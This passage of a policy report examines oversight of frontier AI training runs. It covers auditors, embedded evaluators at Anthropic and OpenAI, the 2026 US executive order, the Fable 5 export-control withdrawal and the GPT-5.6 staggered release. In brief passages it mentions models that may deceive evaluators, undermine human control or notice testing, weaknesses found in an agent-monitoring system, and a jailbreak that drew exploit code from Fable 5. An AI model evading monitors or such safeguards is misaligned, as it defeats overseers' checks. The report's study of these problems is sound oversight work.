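Private auditors could also review training runs. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly cover one system. At the top level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level one and recommend that the leading developers reach level two soon. Levels three and four are not yet feasible, so an auditor today can't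 rule out that a developer is misleading them. Illinois already requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with its frontier AI law, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

| Reviewer | Who chooses the members | Power over a project |
|---|---|---|
| University committee, 2026 policy | The university | Helps write the assessment; oversees the safety plan |
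| P3CO group | HHS | Recommended; the funder decided |
| Board in the 2025 bills | The president | Approves or refuses federal money |
| Independent review body, 2026 policy | Not yet public | Recommends; the funder decides |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's foundation | Can halt a release |
| AISI and CAISI | The government | Test models and advise |
| Private auditor | Usually the company | Reports findings |
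| Embedded assessor | Usually an outside organisation, with the company's agreement | Reports findings; can raise concerns with the company's leaders |

### Embedded assessors in 2026

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. It points out that a model can cause harm before release, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also notice that it is being tested.

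METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. Charnock and colleagues report that one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The investigation at OpenAI that summer was harder because the investigators could not query the model involved in the Hugging Face attack. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

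Companies also had a lot of control over what METR published. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the whole post.

The terms improved in October. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and compared the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Six METR employees have company equipment and desks. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but the company can require narrow redactions of sensitive material. These can matter a lot, as they did in METR's October assessment. Two other evaluators,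 the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will study whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work.

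Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* has the most detailed terms. Its staff get six weeks from early December with a handful of models, a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests, and many records of earlier training and test runs. OpenAI must approve each person and decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full report without redactions. But Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it cannot warn the public before a model's release, when a warning would be most useful.

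OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI has retreated from Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

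Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that any such arrangement has to answer.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents, limits on those agents, model alignment | At least all three |
| How do they get information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, on a par with employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
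| When do they assess? | At the company's choice, at intervals, after events, or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that a review happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
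| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or the government | A named senior employee, then the board, and in time the government |

Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to these recommendations than OpenAI's short pilots do. But all seven questions are about finding and reporting problems. The most an assessor could do is alert a government, and no assessor at either company can stop a training run.

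This limits the comparison with pathogen research. The P3CO group advised a funder that could refuse the project and fund others instead, whereas an AI assessor advises the company that wants to do the training. An embedded assessor is therefore more like a university safety committee with a right to publish than like the P3CO group. If the pilots succeed, they will show that outsiders can work inside an AI company and learn what a reviewer needs to know, but not whether anyone would refuse a run based on what they learned.

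### How often experts agree

Choosing independent experts helps less if they disagree. The NSABB voted 12 to 6 in favor of Fouchier's bird flu paper. A panel of five picked at random from those 18 voters, deciding by majority, would have rejected the paper about 18% of the time. Someone who knew the members' views could have picked a panel to get either answer.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models' judgement about AI safety research by asking them to choose between the proposals in 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points, so it may have done little better than guessing. In November, Wang (2026) repeated the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. They did no better, with two scoring near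 chance and one below it.

The human figure suggests that one qualified reviewer would disagree with the expert answer about a quarter of the time. A panel should do better. If five reviewers each have a 77% chance of matching the expert answer and err independently, a majority will match it about 92% of the time. But reviewers who trained together and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

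The test doesn't measure how well anyone would judge a training plan, because picking the better of two research proposals is different from deciding whether one project is safe enough to start. Reviewers might agree more about a training run because they can check parts of the file, such as the compute and the protection of the weights, but they might agree less about the forecast or how much risk is acceptable. The experts' labels are also opinions, so a reviewer who disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong.

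The results for AI models are a reason to be cautious about using them as reviewers. It seems reasonable to let an AI system find a passage in a million pages of confidential logs, but not yet to let it decide whether the plan is good.

### Pay, staffing, conflicts of interest and capture

An auditor that depends on fees from the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. The problem may be worse in AI than in ordinary accounting, because there are only about a dozen frontier developers and losing one client could cost an auditor much of its income. Brundage and colleagues recommend standardizing contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and urgently looking for other ways to pay auditors. Developers could, for instance, pay into a common fund and let a regulator assign the auditors. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment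 and workspace. That works for a six-week pilot, but a permanent system would need funding.

Such a system would also need many more people. Apollo's pilot takes six people four months, or two person-years. If reviewing a training run took as much work, the 36 frontier runs a year in the earlier example would need 72 full-time reviewers. METR's team at Anthropic has six people. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme to help the profession grow without lowering its standards. They also propose joint teams from several organisations when a single one lacks the expertise. More access would not make up for a shortage of skill. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, which is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*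 (2026).

Anthropic's test for conflicts of interest requires that evaluators not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This is a good start, but it would still allow some ties. Accenture has had a business partnership with Anthropic since 2025, but is far too large to depend on Anthropic. Anthropic also invested in Goodfire that year, so a rival partly owns one of OpenAI's assessors. Neither tie proves bias, but readers of the reports should know about both. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and those disclosures should cover investments in the auditor as well as investments the auditor makes. Their paper has a mild conflict, since its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get some of the auditing work. OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff creates a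 different problem, because a company could use a security check to keep out its harshest critics. Requiring the company to give a written reason for each rejection, which the assessor could publish, would make that harder.

Capture is less visible. Reviewers gradually come to see things as the company does, even if nobody pays them to. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. The evidence on independence comes from METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. METR showed its competence by finding weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, but Anthropic had reason to welcome that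 finding. A report that gave Anthropic a reason to delay a model would be a harder test of METR's independence.

Bank supervision has had the same problem, even though examiners work for the government and have legal powers. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. One person he interviewed said they saw "capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job.

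To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation and would be modelled on the US board that inspects accounting firms. It could catch careless work but would find it harder to tell when a team friendly with the company had asked slightly easier questions. A legal right of access would address the complaint that Anthropic can send METR away. Regularly rotating the assessors would weaken their friendships with company staff, but each new team would need time to learn the company's systems. Because so few people are qualified, some of the replacements would probably have friends there too.

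## US government review of frontier models in 2026

Unlike embedded assessors, who cannot stop a model, the US government intervened in two companies' releases in June 2026. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its newest models three days after launch, and later that month the White House persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. These cases are the closest frontier AI has come to a real test of government review. But the models were already finished, and there is no sign that any official examined either company's plans before training.

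### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, President Trump signed the order, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it is about defending computer networks. Section 3, on reviewing models, gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up two things.

One was a classified set of benchmarks for how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The order gives no indication of where the threshold lies, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the missing definition among the matters Congress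 might examine.

The other was a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. This limited release may come well before the public one. A developer could ask about coverage before training is complete, but the benchmarks can't be run until there is a model to test.

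Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Agencies therefore cannot treat section 3 as a source of licensing power, but section 5 expressly preserves the powers they have under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the classified criteria. There are decent reasons for secrecy, since published cyber tests might help foreign hackers and would let developers train on them. But companies can't plan around a classified threshold, whereas P3CO's trigger was public, though vague.

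### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had taken part in thousands of hours of attacks on Fable's safeguards before the launch. The government therefore had a chance to object before release.

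At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive requiring it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

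The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood it to be about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code.

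If those tests were sound, the withdrawal denied attackers very little. Officials could reply that a trick that works on a fairly harmless request might also work on a dangerous one, and that the model behind Fable 5 was better at exploiting software than any other. Anthropic answered that the technique was narrow, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. This dispute is hard for outsiders to judge because nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic.

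The restrictions ended in stages. Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that the government let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again on June 26. Fortune (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. The Commerce Department lifted the rest of the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and a persistent user might also attract attention. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests. CAISI, the US testing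 centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. If Anthropic is describing CAISI's view fairly, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a recall.

Anthropic also committed to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, notify them quickly of serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint work. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to such commitments. The government thus got much of what the executive order had invited companies to offer voluntarily, but only after using export controls.

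The two sides had no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's tests, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. A scale like this might have shortened the argument, though the companies drafting it would also be subject to its scores.

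### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.6 publicly in late June. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and OSTP, asked it to stagger the release, according to Quartz (2026). On June 26 the company opened a preview to a small group of partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government names and got feedback. But Sam Altman told staff in a memo, quoted by The Information, that the government was "approving access customer by customer".

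OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest version, had not reached the "Critical" level for cyber risk in the company's safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The framework allowed OpenAI to release such a model with safeguards. The government wanted more caution than the framework required, as one would hope an outside reviewer sometimes would, but what worried officials is not public.

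CAISI tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the framework. On August 3 an official confirmed that it was ready but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not reveal who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

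The next day, more than ten companies sent representatives to the White House to go through the text. 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that only the companies at the meeting got the details. Some participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the text may not have been "finalised". The National Cyber Director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were jointly leading the work.

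The most important leak concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) cite three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to these models. 高's sources gave a similar account but said the exemption held for now. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models still lagged behind the best US ones.

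That is a weak reason for an exemption. A capability threshold already leaves out models that are too weak to matter, so the exemption affects only open models strong enough to cross it. The case for prior review is strongest for those models, because nobody can recall published weights or add a better classifier to every copy. A more practical argument is that the US government can't make a Chinese developer wait 30 days, and holding back only American open models might help America's rivals. But the exemption reportedly covers American open models even when their developers could take part.

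The framework's text remained secret through the autumn despite a campaign to have it published, which Stan (2026) describes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration declined in early November to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, although the two had reached an agreement in September after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Public information about the framework's coverage therefore still comes mostly from the order and from unnamed people who have seen or heard about the text.

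### The dispute over British testing

AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its launch. Later, or around the same time, the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release. It dropped that request in October, according to a *Telegraph* story relayed by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment, so the *Telegraph* is the only source for the report.

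A government that thinks a model could help someone break into its systems might want to examine the model first. But excluding AISI would have removed one of the few other public bodies able to test a frontier model, and with it a second opinion independent of the White House. The reversal may not have settled the matter, since two days after the *Telegraph* story, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments among the things the secret framework might restrict.

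### Whether this amounts to licensing

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner makes the fullest case that the government's reviews amount to licensing. Conner is vice president for technology policy at the Center, a left-leaning think tank. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He also argues that the controls on Anthropic serve as an implicit threat, because the next company that officials approach will know what might happen if it refuses.

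People with different politics have reached a similar view. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, has called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

The administration denies that companies need its permission to release models. A White House official told Axios about GPT-5.6 that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models, citing the order's clause on licensing. A week earlier, however, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that officials worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

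OpenAI calls its own delay voluntary but doesn't want this kind of access process to become the long-term default. Anthropic obeyed the directive while disputing it, and warned that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied it to everyone. Anthropic still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

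The word "licensing" is close to literally correct in Anthropic's case. The June 30 letter to the company stated that a licence was "no longer required" to export the two models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The licence had been required only for foreign access, but Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so the restriction kept the models from everybody.

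It is less clear how voluntary OpenAI's decision was. No law made the company wait, and *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Anthropic had also staggered a launch before the order existed, holding back an earlier Mythos model in April. Still, OpenAI agreed to limit its release two weeks after Anthropic, its main rival, suddenly lost its best products. We would need to see a company refuse a request to know how voluntary the system is, and no company is known to have tried.

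Conner's deeper worry is that a president could show favouritism by holding back one company's model while letting a competitor release a similar one, or by giving one political party early access before an election. These examples are hypothetical, and he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court over whether the company was a "supply chain risk", so the government needed to show that it had a technical reason for the controls, and a letter without specifics did not show this.

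### How it compares with prior review

| | Order 14409 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Classified cyber benchmarks, if the developer asks | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | Officials' concern after a preview of the model |
| Reviewer | NSA director decides which models are covered | Commerce Department; CAISI tested safeguards | White House offices and senior officials; CAISI tested the model |
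| Evidence | Access to the model | The report, tests and a new classifier | Tests and answers from company staff |
| Time | Up to 30 days of access | No known limit; controls lasted 18 days | No known limit; preview lasted 13 days |
| Reasons | No duty to publish any | No specifics in the letter | General security concerns |
| Appeal | None in the order | Negotiation | Negotiation |

Reviewers under P3CO considered a pathogen experiment before anyone had made the virus, whereas the June 2026 reviews came after companies had paid to train the models and put one of them on sale. The remedies were a better classifier and fewer customers, neither of which would help someone decide whether a training run should begin. The Anthropic directive also covered internal deployment, since foreign employees lost access along with customers. But it applied to those employees because of their nationality,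 and it did not stop Anthropic from training a successor.

Cyber risk also dominated the review. Under the order, a model could be excellent at helping someone make a virus, or at deceiving its overseers, and still not be covered. Officials did have some wider concerns about GPT-5.6, including its biology skills, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026). But cyber risk is probably the easiest of these dangers to review late. Testers can try an attack on a sealed network and see whether it works. Defenders can use a few weeks of early access to fix their software, but 30 days would be too short to vaccinate a country against a new virus.

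The order relies on developers to flag their own models, because the benchmarks are applied only after a developer approaches the government. With Fable 5, a third party raised the alarm. That worked quickly, but Amazon's researchers could test the model only because it was available outside Anthropic. Outsiders can't test a model that is only planned, so they can't raise a similar alarm about it.

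It is unclear how strong the reviewers' technical support was. Ball wrote, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that CAISI had been under a stop-work order for most of the dispute with Anthropic. But CAISI had tested Fable's safeguards by June 30 and GPT-5.6 by July 7, so if Ball was right, the stop-work order must have had exceptions or ended before those tests. The executive order provides no new money, and accepting Anthropic's offer of staff and computing power would make the testers partly dependent on a company they test.

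They are not independent of the president either. Around the end of June, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled that presidents can dismiss the heads of most agencies at will. Ben Rossen, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, concluded that Congress could no longer protect the leaders of an AI commission from removal if the commission could license training runs or restrict deployments. Such a commission could still employ good scientists, but the president could replace its leaders if they refused a favoured company's run or approved a disfavoured one's.

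The government did fairly well on speed. Both episodes ended in less than three weeks, while the 2026 pathogen policy allows its review body 90 days. But officials had no deadline and could have held either model back for longer. The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite concern, that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Both problems could occur in the same system, with testers rushing through a difficult model while a company waits on officials who have no deadline.

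A company that thinks officials have made a mistake has few options. The order creates no right enforceable in court, as is standard for executive orders. The export control law that the Commerce Department normally uses also exempts the department's decisions from the main statute for challenging federal agencies, though a company could still bring a constitutional claim. Ball thinks the courts will eventually have to decide whether making and using frontier AI is protected speech. A lawsuit could take years, and a model may be out of date within months, so a company in Anthropic's position would probably negotiate even if it had a strong case.

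## Delay, sunk costs and pressure to approve

A model can be out of date within months, so its developer will resist any long wait and reviewers will feel pressure to hurry. The two bird flu projects that HHS approved are the best-documented example of how long the wait can be and why.

### Where the time went

| Step for the two flu projects | Date |
|---|---|
| Pass peer review and receive funding | 2013 |
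| Funding pause begins | October 17, 2014 |
| Funding pause ends | December 19, 2017 |
| NIAID refers both projects to HHS | 2018 |
| NIAID releases the money | 2019 |

ASPR gives only the years of the last two steps. For Kawaoka's project, Cushman (2019) reports in *Why The Scientific Debate Over A UW Bird Flu Study* that NIAID took more than a year after the pause to restore funding. *Science* first reported the restored funding in February 2019. Kawaoka's experiments were therefore on hold for about 52 months. The pause took 38 of those, and referral and review together took at most 14. The review could have lasted anywhere from a few weeks to most of a year. NIAID then supported the project for only about another 18 months.

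The awards that NIH suspended in 2025 are stuck in the same way. After 16 months there is still no sign of a working review body to examine them. In both cases most of the delay came from stopping the work before the rules and reviewers were ready. A government that wanted to review AI training runs could avoid this delay by hiring the reviewers first.

### How long reviews take

The 2026 policy sets a target of 90 days, or 30 days for an expedited case. This period starts when the review body receives its materials, so it doesn't include the time the scientist and the university committee spend writing the risk assessment. No measured times exist yet.

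In ethics review of medical research, applicants often take longer than reviewers. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one study through 14 US boards. The boards took 14 days on average to approve it, but the local researchers had taken 45 days to submit it. *Pandemic preparedness and responsiveness of research review committees* reports that reviewers at a Kenyan institute took a median of 19 days to give their first comments on new Covid-19 studies, against a target of 14, and researchers then took a median of 24 days to reply.

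Extra committees add time. *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board* reports that studies at the University of California, San Diego, that also needed a biosafety committee's review took a median of 118 days to get ethics approval. Critics of ethics review cite longer delays, such as the median of 216 days to central approval that *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"* gives for one large study. That count starts at the project's kickoff call, so it includes the applicants' own preparation.

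An AI developer would probably prepare its file faster than a university, because it has more staff and more money at stake. Ninety days still looks optimistic for a new agency's first cases, and an agency that promises a review time should specify whether it includes days spent waiting for answers.

### What 90 days would cost an AI developer

The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Epoch AI estimates that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer who started later would have better chips and algorithms. But companies can release models much more often than that. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, reported in November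 2026 that Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks. At that rate a company would release about seven during a 90-day review, though many releases are new versions of an existing model and don't need a new pre-training run.

Take a hypothetical developer that has reserved 100,000 accelerators (AI chips) at $2 an hour each. The chips cost

100,000 × $2 × 24 = $4.8 million a day,

so 90 idle days would cost $432 million. The 29-day run in the invented file would cost about $139 million, less than a third of that.

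The result depends heavily on the price of chips and on how they are used in the meantime. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median advertised price in November 2026 at $5.45 an hour for the newest chips and $1.60 for the previous group, which includes Nvidia's H100. Large customers can usually negotiate lower prices.

| Hypothetical case, 100,000 chips and a 90-day review | Cost of the wait |
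|---|---|
| Older chips at $1.60, all idle | $346 million |
| Chips at $2, all idle | $432 million |
| Newest chips at $5.45, all idle | $1.18 billion |
| $2; other work recovers 80% of the rent | $86 million |
| $2, all idle; review starts 60 days before the chips are ready | $144 million |
| $2; early start and other work combined | $29 million |
| Review starts 90 days before the chips are ready | Nothing in chip rent |

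Few companies would leave the chips idle. When the 2014 pause stopped the flu experiments, the scientists used their grants for other research, and an AI company can likewise use its chips to serve customers or run small experiments. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices in 2026, so a company could probably also rent out its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes shifting computing to other uses as a way to slow AI development. In its example, research on new capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%.

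Starting the review early saves the most money of the options in the table, but it requires the developer to settle its plan early too. A developer that changes its method a week before training would have to amend the file or wait.

A leading company could afford even the full $432 million, though a start-up might not survive the bill. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so $432 million would be about 4% of that. The bill doesn't include sales lost to a competitor that released first, which could easily be worth more than the rent.

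### Rivals who don't have to wait

A delayed run does not have to produce a worse model. If training algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer whose researchers kept working during a 90-day review could start with methods about 1.3 times as efficient. But its rivals' methods would have improved too, and some rivals might already have finished training.

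A rule that made every developer wait would remove much of this disadvantage, which is part of the appeal of the common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed. Kaplan replied that he was eager to work on shared measures. Anthropic also expects its own figures, including how it divides its computing power, to change if companies coordinate on pace. These are statements of intent, and no leading developer appears to have held back a training run on this basis.

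Pauses are harder to coordinate across countries. When flu researchers ended their voluntary moratorium in January 2013, they agreed to resume only where governments had set clear rules. The United States, the largest funder of flu research, had not yet done so (Los Angeles Times, *Controversial bird flu research to resume*), so scientists in countries with clear rules could restart before American ones. During the later funding pause, some scientists wondered whether the work would move to laboratories overseas (KAXE, *NIH lifts ban on research that could make deadly viruses even worse*, 2017). A reviewer of AI training runs would hear the same argument about China for almost every large run, and could not easily tell when it was true.

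Companies also press for shorter reviews before any review begins. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a May 2026 draft of Executive Order 14409 allowed the government up to 90 days with a model and that some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows 30. Nothing public suggests that anyone based the 30-day limit on how long the tests take.

### Why it gets harder to refuse

Money already spent is gone whether or not a project continues, so it should not affect the decision. But a refusal can reasonably become harder to justify as a run goes on, because finishing the run costs less. Suppose a run costs $140 million and the finished model would be worth $500 million to society, leaving aside any harm it might do.

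- **Before the run:** finishing is worth 500 − 140 = $360 million, so a reviewer should refuse if the expected harm is greater than that.
- **Halfway through:** only $70 million is left to pay, and the figure rises to $430 million.
- **At the end:** nothing is left to pay, and it rises to $500 million.

All of this is reasonable. Reviewers would commit the sunk-cost fallacy if they treated the $140 million as money that approval could still save, and refused at the end only if the expected harm exceeded $640 million.

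Psychologists have found that people often make the mistake of continuing a project because they have already spent money on it. In a 1985 study, Arkes and Blumer asked people to imagine running an airline that could spend $1 million on developing a plane, although a competitor already had a better one. When the money would finish a project that was 90% complete, 41 of 48 people chose to spend it. When nothing had been spent yet, 10 of 60 did.

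Feeling responsible for the first decision makes people more reluctant to stop. Staw (1976) had business students split $20 million between two divisions of an imaginary company. Students who had earlier backed a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million, while those told that someone else had made the choice gave it about $9 million. These were classroom exercises with no real money, but Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) found a similar pattern at 132 California banks, which were more likely to write off bad loans after senior managers had left.

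AI companies spend much of their money before anyone could review a particular run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to the final training runs of released models. Final runs took about 23% of this spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Data centres also need most of their money up front. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Executives will cite this spending when they seek approval, but it is not a good reason to approve a dangerous run, because the company could reuse both the research and the data centre after a refusal.

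Approving a training run in stages limits how much money a refusal wastes. If the reviewer approves a $140 million run only as far as the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, stopping there wastes about $14 million. This works only if the company can also get out of its other commitments. A contract to pay for 100,000 chips whether or not the run continues would bring back most of the pressure to approve.

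Staged review also has a drawback. Staw's results suggest that a reviewer who has approved a run at three checkpoints, and is therefore partly responsible for it, may be reluctant to stop it at the fourth. Someone else could make the later decisions, using the earlier reviewer's notes. A new reviewer would need time to learn the case, so it may be enough to bring one in only when a result falls outside its forecast range.

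### Reviewers with a deadline

Drug regulation provides the best evidence on how deadlines affect reviewers. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return commits to review times. FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* says the current goals came from discussions with industry and public stakeholders. For a new drug, the agency's usual goal is to decide within ten months of formally accepting the application, or within six months for a priority case.

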